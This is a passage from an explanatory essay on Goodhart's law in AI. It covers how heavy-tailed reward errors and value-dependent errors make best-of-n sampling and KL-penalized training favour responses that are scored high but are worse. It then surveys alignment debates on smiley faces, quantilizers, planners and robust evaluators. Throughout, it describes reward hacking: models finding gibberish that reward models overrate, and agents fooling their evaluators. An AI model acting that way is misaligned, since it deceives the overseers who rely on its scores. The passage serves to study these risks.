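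This changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. One example is a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its variance is 3, so the table also includes a normal error with that variance.

| Score | Expected value, normal error with variance 1 | Expected value, normal error with variance 3 | Expected value, Student error with variance 3 |
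|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With Student error, the expected value peaks at a score between 3 and 4, then falls back towards the average of 0. At a score of 2, this error is less harmful than normal error with the same variance, so a researcher who checked only moderate scores could conclude that the score with Student error is better.

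The reason is how quickly larger errors become improbable. As v increases, the logarithm of its density falls at a rate of v. For a normal error x, the rate is x, so the most probable split has v = x, or 3 and 3 for a score of 6. For the Student error, the rate is 4x/(x² + 3), which falls towards 0 as x grows, so the most probable explanation for a very high score is a huge error and an unremarkable value. An exponential error with a scale of 1 lies between these cases. Its rate is always 1, so the expected v levels off at 1 as the score rises.

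El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the levelling off weak Goodhart and the decline strong Goodhart. In their model with a bounded goal and a power-law error, the expected goal rises, falls sharply and returns to its unoptimized average. By their rough estimate for such errors, if measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may already be harmful. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

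*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proved that the same three outcomes occur in best-of-n sampling when true values are bounded and errors are independent. The tail of the errors determines whether quality eventually falls, and the correlation affects when. In simulations with up to 512 samples, Student errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at every correlation tested. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality rose throughout, although by the theorem it must eventually fall. So a heavy tail may have no visible effect at the number of samples a developer uses.

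### When errors depend on the value

Independence between error and value is a strong assumption, and without it even normally distributed errors can make optimization harmful. Suppose each response's score is its value plus an error. Half of all responses are good, with a value of 1 and an error with standard deviation 1. The rest are bad, with a value of −1 and an error with standard deviation 2. About 79% of the responses that score 2 are good, but more than 99% of those that score 6 are bad, because a score of 6 requires an error of 5 standard deviations for a good response and only 3.5 for a bad one.

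Gui and colleagues proved a general version of this. If errors are normally distributed and their variance is largest at one true value, almost all responses with extreme scores will have that value, even if it is worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an extreme example in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit, although the error has the same mean and variance at every value of the goal and only the heaviness of its tail changes.

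Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate how many samples it takes for the best wrong answer to catch up with the best right one. With normal scores, the number is roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w are those for wrong ones. The formula applies when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. For the good and bad responses above, it gives e², or about 7 samples.

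### What a KL penalty can guarantee

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can completely fail to protect against reward errors if rewards are heavy-tailed. In the paper, the reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error.

Their first theorem concerns any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some other distribution has a mean above the target and a KL divergence below the limit. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean, and the KL divergence is about

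(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

Suppose P(U > t) is 1/t³. With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the mean rises by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If P(U > t) were e^(−t), the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats. A second theorem covers light tails in general. If the KL divergence is bounded, so is the mean, and the mean approaches its original level as the divergence approaches zero.

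Kwa and colleagues extend the first result to language models, assuming that each new token is appended to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some model almost identical to it in KL divergence has an arbitrarily high average reward. If true value is light-tailed, that model may have no more true value than the original. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, and it doesn't require error and value to be independent.

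The more encouraging theorem applies when value and error are independent and light-tailed, value has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution. Under these conditions, the average true value of the best model under the penalty grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Two further theorems apply when the KL penalty is replaced by a rule that keeps only outputs with rewards above a threshold. Both assume that error and value are independent and that average value is finite. As the threshold rises, average value returns to its unoptimized level if the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and value has no upper limit, average value grows without limit.

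The catastrophic Goodhart theorem shows that bad models with high rewards exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together. Limiting the reward to a fixed range also rules out the theorem's infinite rewards, though it can distort the goal if real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

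No text of limited length can have an infinite reward, so a real model's rewards can only resemble a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia-based model's rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's for 16,000 sequences written by a Llama model. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous.

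Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of the theorem's large gains for few nats, although a stronger search might find a better sequence.

Newer evidence suggests that whether a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed depends on how the inputs are found. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when reinforcement learning was used to find gibberish that a Skywork reward model scored highly, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail. With a KL penalty, the targeted reward kept rising while a second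 reward model's score rose and then fell.

They also raised ordinary rewards to powers of up to 10 while preserving their signs, which makes the tail heavier without changing the ranking of any two responses. Training against these rewards made the gold reward rise at first and then collapse. Best-of-n sampling would have chosen the same responses with either set of rewards, because it uses only rankings. The tail of the reward distribution therefore affects reinforcement learning in a way that it doesn't affect best-of-n sampling. Papers also differ in what they call a heavy tail. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, measures the tail separately for each prompt, and calls it heavy if many responses score close to the maximum.

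Independent light-tailed errors should not cause the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value, and Yano and colleagues' results support this. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but wrong responses' scores often varied more. As more responses are sampled, this greater variation eventually favours wrong answers, even when the scores have normal tails.

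Failures still seem uncommon when few responses are sampled. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were correct at least as often as average. All six exceptions were on a programming test. On that test, one model's choices were most accurate with two samples and 5.9 percentage points less accurate with 32. Three other models, including one with 340 billion parameters, did worse than random choice. These results don't show what happens with thousands of responses per prompt.

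The spread of the top scores poorly predicted where limiting the number of samples would help. The correctness of high-scoring responses and ordinary ranking accuracy were both much better predictors. A developer therefore can't identify a dangerous tail from the scores alone.

### Four checks

A first test of a maximizing input is to run it on independently trained models. If only one of them responds strongly, the input probably exploits a quirk of that model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) finds bad responses this way, by searching for text that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. It treats a response as unlike the training data if the models' disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above normal. The dotted squares that OpenCLIP matched to captions do badly on this test, since squares made for one model worked poorly on DINOv3. Agreement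 is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on similar data can share an error. For example, people could not identify the class of a static-like image even when at least nine of ten networks agreed on it.

The second check is to look at ordinary inputs with intermediate scores. If a unit's maximizing image shows curves, photographs with stronger curves should activate it more, and this should hold beyond the nine highest-scoring photographs. Checking several score levels is better than checking two. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that true reward can change direction at most once as optimization increases, which would make a decline easy to locate. But Gui and colleagues' theorem for best-of-n sampling allows as many changes of direction as there are in the relationship between score rank and quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations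 for one heavy-tailed error suggest that the goal can rise, fall and rise again, though they warn that the numerical results may be unreliable. The inputs also need to include high enough scores. With 64 samples, nearly half of best-of-n selections come from the top 1% of responses, a group too small to affect most averages.

A researcher with access to the network can also compare how it processes the maximizing input and ordinary inputs. Similar activations in the layers before the chosen unit suggest that the same features make the unit respond to both. One matching layer isn't enough, because metamers match a natural image's activations at a late layer and can still look like noise. Differences in background can cause a mismatch across a whole layer, so the most useful comparison would cover only the earlier units that contribute most to the chosen one.

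The strongest check is an outcome that the search did not optimize, such as the firing of a real neuron or people's judgement of a summary. The outcome should not share the score's likely errors. A happiness rating is therefore a weak check on the images optimized for stated preferences, and a second reward model built on the same language model as the first is a weak check on the first. Walker and colleagues' mouse experiment measured the neurons themselves, so an error in the predictive network could not have produced the strong responses.

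## What follows for optimizing learned values

Some proposals for safe AI would have a network learn what people value and then have a more capable system optimize for what the network learned. Critics expect such a network to have the same trouble with extreme inputs that reward models and image classifiers have. Their argument, which was first made about smiles, is older than most of the experiments.

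### Smiles and smiley faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make very intelligent machines love people. Simple machines would learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more capable ones as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that a superintelligence with a goal of "smiles" would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

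Hibbard replied in 2006 that this assumed a very poor implementation. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than people, who can easily tell a molecular smiley face from a happy person.

Yudkowsky's example simplifies Hibbard's proposal, which covered voices and body language as well as faces. But Hibbard's reply relies on the recognizer being accurate, and a recognizer can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still respond most strongly to a strange one, as LeNet did with handwritten digits. Hibbard could have added smiley faces to the training data, labelled as not happy, but similar retraining did not protect Nguyen and colleagues' digit classifiers.

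Yudkowsky returned to the exchange in 2008, when he described the real problem as one of communication, because no training data available early in an AI's development could fully settle the boundaries of a category like "good". He returned to it again in 2011 and accused Hibbard of assuming that an intelligent machine would interpret its goal as its designers intended. A superintelligence might understand that its designers wanted happy people and still make smiley faces, because smiley faces satisfy its goal.

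Readers still argue about whether Yudkowsky expected machines to misunderstand human values or to understand them and not care. His defenders say the two views are compatible. A limited set of examples doesn't determine where the learned score peaks, so the designers can't know what the machine will pursue, and by the time it works out what they meant, it has no reason to switch. Critics answer that deep learning has changed this order, since networks now learn complicated human concepts long before anyone has built a superintelligence. They point to another passage from 2008, in which he mocked the idea of producing a chess program by training a neural network on won and lost games. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, although it also used a tree search to choose its moves.

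### Learning values as well as faces

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) discusses Yudkowsky's related claim that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single component could ruin everything. For instance, a machine whose values left out boredom might prefer a future that repeats one perfect moment forever.

Grace answers that this only shows what happens when a component drops to zero. A face without a nose also stops looking like a face, but networks that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. A child drawing from memory might, just as an adult writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace showed eight portraits from a face-generating website, without picking the best ones, and all of them looked normal. Grace had once seen a generated face made of neon green goo, but guessed that developers could make such failures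 rare if they cared to.

The essay also argues that an AI's values don't have to match anyone's exactly. People's values differ, and even one person might end up with different values depending on how their reflection went. An AI whose values fell inside that range would be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to other people. More training data should bring the AI's values even closer to human ones. Grace sets aside the case where training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values, and accepts that its actual values could then differ from them by almost any amount.

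How reassuring this is depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose a learned score agrees with a person's judgement almost perfectly, except on one possible future in a billion, which it rates far too highly. The average error is tiny, but a search for the highest score will select that future. In a recorded conversation about the essay, Ronny Fernandez suggested a measure that accounts for this problem, namely how much would be lost, by one person's values, if someone else's values controlled the whole universe. He and the other speaker, Ege Erdil, thought the loss could be very large even between two people. Grace allows for that possibility, and remarks that anyone who believes it has a more general problem than AI.

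### The most face-like face

Fernandez also asked Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares for their reactions. Soares replied on Twitter with several brief objections, including "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that AIs can certainly figure out what a face is, but the most face-like thing they can find is not much like a human face.

It isn't obvious which number one should maximize to test this. The website's portraits came from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of generated images and real photographs and estimates the probability that each one is real. The generator learns to raise that estimate for its own images, and the discriminator learns to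 get it right. If the mixture is half and half, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

The discriminator gives a score of 0.75 to an image three times as probable among photographs as among generated images. If the generator became perfect, every realistic face would get 0.5. The score therefore depends on how real faces compare with the generator's current fakes, so it doesn't quite measure how face-like an image is. Training barely constrains the score for images that neither a camera nor the generator would produce.

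One reader of the exchange instead gave a face generator, StyleGAN2-ADA, its most probable latent code. Latent codes are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so that code is all zeros. The generator produced an ordinary face.

Critics answered that this tests the wrong thing, because picking the most probable code is a way of looking for a typical output. Someone who wants a very good essay wants the one that scores highest on some measure of quality, not the most probable one, which for a language model might be one word repeated over and over. The measure also has to stay accurate during the search for a high score. On this view, a face generator is a poor model of a system that pursues values, because it never maximizes a score for its images when it runs.

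Defenders of the analogy argued that people freeze a discriminator and search for the image it scores highest only when they want something horrifying, so there is no reason to assume that future AI developers would do the equivalent. Erdil replied that people avoid the technique because they know it fails, and that its failure illustrates the danger of connecting a powerful optimizer to a learned model.

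Several people in the discussion predicted what image the discriminator would score highest, though one admitted they hadn't tested this. Experiments on other networks partly support Soares. Plain searches for a maximizing input usually return noise for standard image classifiers, but not for adversarially trained ones. Bladon and Bent's search on a simulated face area returned jumbled faces. A strange maximum doesn't necessarily mean that a system understands faces poorly. Some macaque face cells respond most to impossible cartoon faces, though the monkeys presumably know what a face is.

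Erdil raised two further differences between faces and values that seem to damage the analogy more than the dispute about GANs does. People can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly, so an image that looks like a face to everyone is one, but a plan can look excellent and be terrible. A network trained on people's judgements of plans would learn which plans look good to people, and a search for the plans it rates highest would find ones that look better than they are. The stakes also differ. A face generator that produces green goo once in a million images harms nobody, and its developers can fix it afterwards, but a low average error rate is not enough when one failure could be catastrophic.

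### Three separate claims

People on both sides often argue about different claims. Grace's faces are evidence that a model can represent human values, in the sense that it can tell better outcomes from worse ones across ordinary cases. Soares doesn't deny this. It is also consistent with the old complaint that the AI will know what people want and not care, because a model can represent what people want accurately even if that representation has little influence on what it does.

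Whether the score built on that representation stays reliable under optimization is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. Strong searches have found gibberish that a reward model rates above good answers, but choosing among a few dozen responses rarely did harm in Gui and colleagues' tests. So a score that is good enough for a mild search can be useless for a strong one.

An agent built on the score would not necessarily look for its maximum. An image generator doesn't. Reinforcement learning does push a model towards higher scores, but it usually stops well before the maximum, and the trained model may only have picked up habits that scored well during training. Soares's objection is strongest against an agent that searches hard for the maximum of a score that becomes unreliable under that search. Someone could refuse to run such an agent while accepting everything Grace writes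 about faces, and Soares's reply doesn't imply that anyone needs to build one.

### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggesting that a powerful AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give two different results. Duncan Sabien defended a similar view with a drawing that represents the training data as a simple outline and the AI as a much more complicated shape, which only has to match the outline where somebody checks. Many different shapes would meet that requirement, and most of them are not what the programmers had in mind.

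The writer Zack Davis, who also thinks it quite probable that AI will kill everyone, objected that this picture gets neural networks wrong. Many functions fit the training data, but training strongly favours simple ones. Davis cited Draxler and colleagues, who found in 2018 that separately trained networks are connected by continuous paths of networks that perform about equally well. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained on different data can arrive at such similar internal representations that one network can use another's without further training. Davis also argued that if the outcome of training were unpredictable, it would be hard to explain why adjusting language models with feedback from other models works at all.

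Davis's account of why current language models seem fairly safe is close to Grace's argument. Developers don't have to write down human values, because they train the model on an enormous amount of human writing and it produces more of the same. They therefore can't leave out boredom by forgetting to list it. Davis expects this protection to weaken as more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, where a mistaken reward reinforces the wrong behaviour, and as AIs train other AIs on data that people have no time to read.

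MIRI's side replied that the simplest function that fits the data isn't necessarily friendly. It may follow regularities that its developers never noticed, and it could look weird and complicated to them. MIRI's side also asked how reassuring it is that people can inspect today's training data if the companies plan to use much more data written by AI.

Evidence from image networks suggests that each side is describing a different part of the input space. Networks can give very similar outputs for ordinary inputs but different outputs for extreme ones, as Nguyen and colleagues' two copies of AlexNet did for most fooling images. The results Davis cites are about performance and representations on ordinary data, so they support the claim that training gives predictable results there, but they provide little evidence about where the maximum is.

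### Quantilizers

One way out is to limit the search. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed in 2016 that an AI should choose at random from among the better options instead of taking the best one. Such a system, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution γ over actions, such as the actions a careful person might take. It ranks them by score, keeps the top share q, and draws one of those with the same relative probabilities as before:

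p(a) = γ(a)/q for actions in the top share, and 0 for all others

No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

average cost under p ≤ (1/q) × average cost under γ

Suppose one in a million of the person's plans would end in disaster. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of those plans makes each plan at most 100 times as probable, so it causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 plans. This holds even if the disastrous plans score highest, and nobody has to know in advance what the disaster would be. No distribution within this 100-fold limit has a higher average score, because the quantilizer already gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as the limit allows.

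Developers already use a similar method, best-of-100 sampling, which has the same cap of 100. The protection weakens as the selection gets stricter. With q at one in a million, the bound in the example is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The bound also limits harm but doesn't guarantee any benefit, since heavy-tailed errors can make the top 1% no better than average.

Using a quantilizer separately for each decision in a long series can make a disaster much more likely. Suppose a disaster takes five steps, and at each step a person would choose the dangerous option 1% of the time. If the choices are independent, a person would take all five once in 10 billion attempts. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of options at every step would take all five every time if the dangerous options always scored highest. If it picked from the top 1% of whole plans instead, the chance would be at most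 one in 100 million, but the AI would have to commit to a plan in advance.

The most serious objection is that the base distribution γ can include dangerous plans. A person might try to "build a machine that maximizes expected utility", so that plan isn't especially improbable under γ, and it may well score highly. A quantilizer could therefore select it and build the kind of optimizer it was meant to replace. A base distribution that excluded such plans would be safer, but someone would have to recognize all of them. A narrow base also limits what the system can achieve, because a plan that no person would think of has zero probability, which remains zero when multiplied by 100.

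### Sampling plans that are likely to be good

Some defenders of the face analogy would have an AI plan the way image generators draw. One model learns which sequences of events are realistic, another judges whether a sequence is good, and the planner samples from the realistic ones given that they are good:

P(plan | good) = P(plan) × P(good | plan) / P(good)

They argue that the failure to worry about with this planner is a realistic plan for the wrong outcome, like a lifelike picture of a corpse when someone asked for a happy child, and that the cure is a better judge. In their view, the planner wouldn't fail by producing the equivalent of a grotesque face, because an unrealistic plan wouldn't work.

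Since P(good | plan) can't exceed 1, no plan becomes more than 1/P(good) times as probable as it was. If the judge accepts 1% of realistic plans, the cap is 100, the same as for the quantilizer. People who generate images often raise the judge's term to a power w to strengthen its influence, which removes the cap. Suppose the judge gives nearly every plan a 50% chance of being good, but gives 99% to one misleading plan in a million. At w = 1, about two in a million samples are misleading plans. At w = 10 the share is 0.09%, and at w = 20 it is 46%.

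Critics also say that staying close to typical examples sacrifices quality. This is fine for faces, because a good picture of a face is fairly typical. One critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce faces only with great difficulty, if at all, even with a face classifier guiding it. Good futures may be as far from a planner's training data as faces are from that generator's. Defenders reply that the planner can learn from its own simulated plans, and so isn't limited to what people have already done. That makes it more capable, but a plan can then count as typical because it resembles the planner's own simulations, which is a weaker guarantee than resembling human conduct.

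Sampling at w = 1 still has this problem when a task is hard. If one realistic plan in a trillion would cure a certain disease, and one in 10 billion would only convince the judge that it had, then 99% of the sampled plans are fakes, because the judge accepts both kinds. This happens without any search for a maximum, because successes are so rare that even very uncommon mistakes outnumber them.

### Evaluators that withstand a search

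Every proposal so far would work better with a better judge. Developers can retrain the judge on whatever the search finds. They already do this with reward models, though further rounds tend to bring smaller gains. Defenders of learned planners expect to keep improving the judge and the planner together, and to test both in simulations before letting them act.

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) doubts that this can keep up with a very capable planner. Turner imagines an idealized evaluator, in which enhanced humans spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and Turner argues that at least one would impair all of these people and make them return a huge number. In a follow-up essay, Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will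 train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter.

A commenter answered that the evaluators could spend the first 4,999 years improving themselves and their tools, and if they still weren't sure they could look at the plan safely, they could return an error instead of a number. Turner replied that anything short of perfect robustness would still get hacked. That seems too quick, because an evaluator that may refuse doesn't have to score every plan correctly. It only has to avoid approving bad plans, and it can reject any number of good ones to be safe. But it does have to recognize when a plan is unfamiliar, and it can fail to do so, as Hein and colleagues' retrained classifier did with certain unfamiliar photographs.

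A harder problem is that robustness only protects the judgements the evaluator learned. If those came from people, a perfectly robust evaluator still approves anything that people would approve. One critic compared this to a Potemkin village, a fake settlement built to impress a visitor, and pointed out that the method works only if faking success is at least as hard as achieving it. Faking and achieving are the same thing for a picture of a face, but a plan to reform an economy might be much easier to fake than to get right.

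### Agents that don't look for the highest rating

Turner concludes that nobody should build an agent whose aim is a high rating. The essay describes a mother who wants her child to do well at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about whether she would judge the work to be hard. Only the child who cares about her judgment gains from fooling her. An agent that wants a high estimate of the number of diamonds has the same incentive to fool whatever produces the estimate, and Turner thinks it a mistake to expect diamonds from it.

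This is a claim about what a trained agent wants, and it doesn't rule out giving rewards during training. A reward changes how an agent thinks, but the agent need not come to want the reward. Turner doesn't object to planning either. In the follow-up essay, the child who values hard work notices that chatting about a video game before class will be distracting later, and makes an excuse to leave. The child picks the better of a couple of options without looking for the plan that would produce the strongest feeling of having worked hard. Turner reports usually considering at most three plans. Turner also expects an intelligent agent to steer away from thoughts that would fool it, because being fooled gets it less of what it wants.

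Turner thinks an agent that considers every possible plan would lose out to one that limits its search, because it has to spend effort defending its judgement against its own search. Some readers had worried about the opposite. Another reader argued that real planners are uncertain and would choose with something like a softmax instead of taking the maximum, but this makes little difference when the gaps between scores are large. If one option scores 10 points above the only alternative, a softmax picks it 99.995% of the time.

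People don't maximize a rating, but they still join cults and fall for strange ideologies. Turner attributes most such cases to deliberate deception by other people, but a commenter replied that many harmful ideas come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might encounter as many bad ideas as that society does. Turner accepted that dangerous thoughts may be more common than the essay had assumed. Considering only three plans doesn't make an agent safe either, because training may have shaped the process that generates them to favour plans that look good.

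The hardest objection to answer is that someone must first give the agent the right values. Turner has sketched how training might make an agent value diamonds, but concedes that an agent of this kind with bad values would still be deadly. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that the danger depends on the size of the errors, so a small gap between what a person rates highly and what that person wants could be less dangerous than a large error in the values that training instils. An agent also uses its own standards to avoid being fooled, so it may consider something an excellent idea even if its designers would call it a trick that exploits a flaw in its values.
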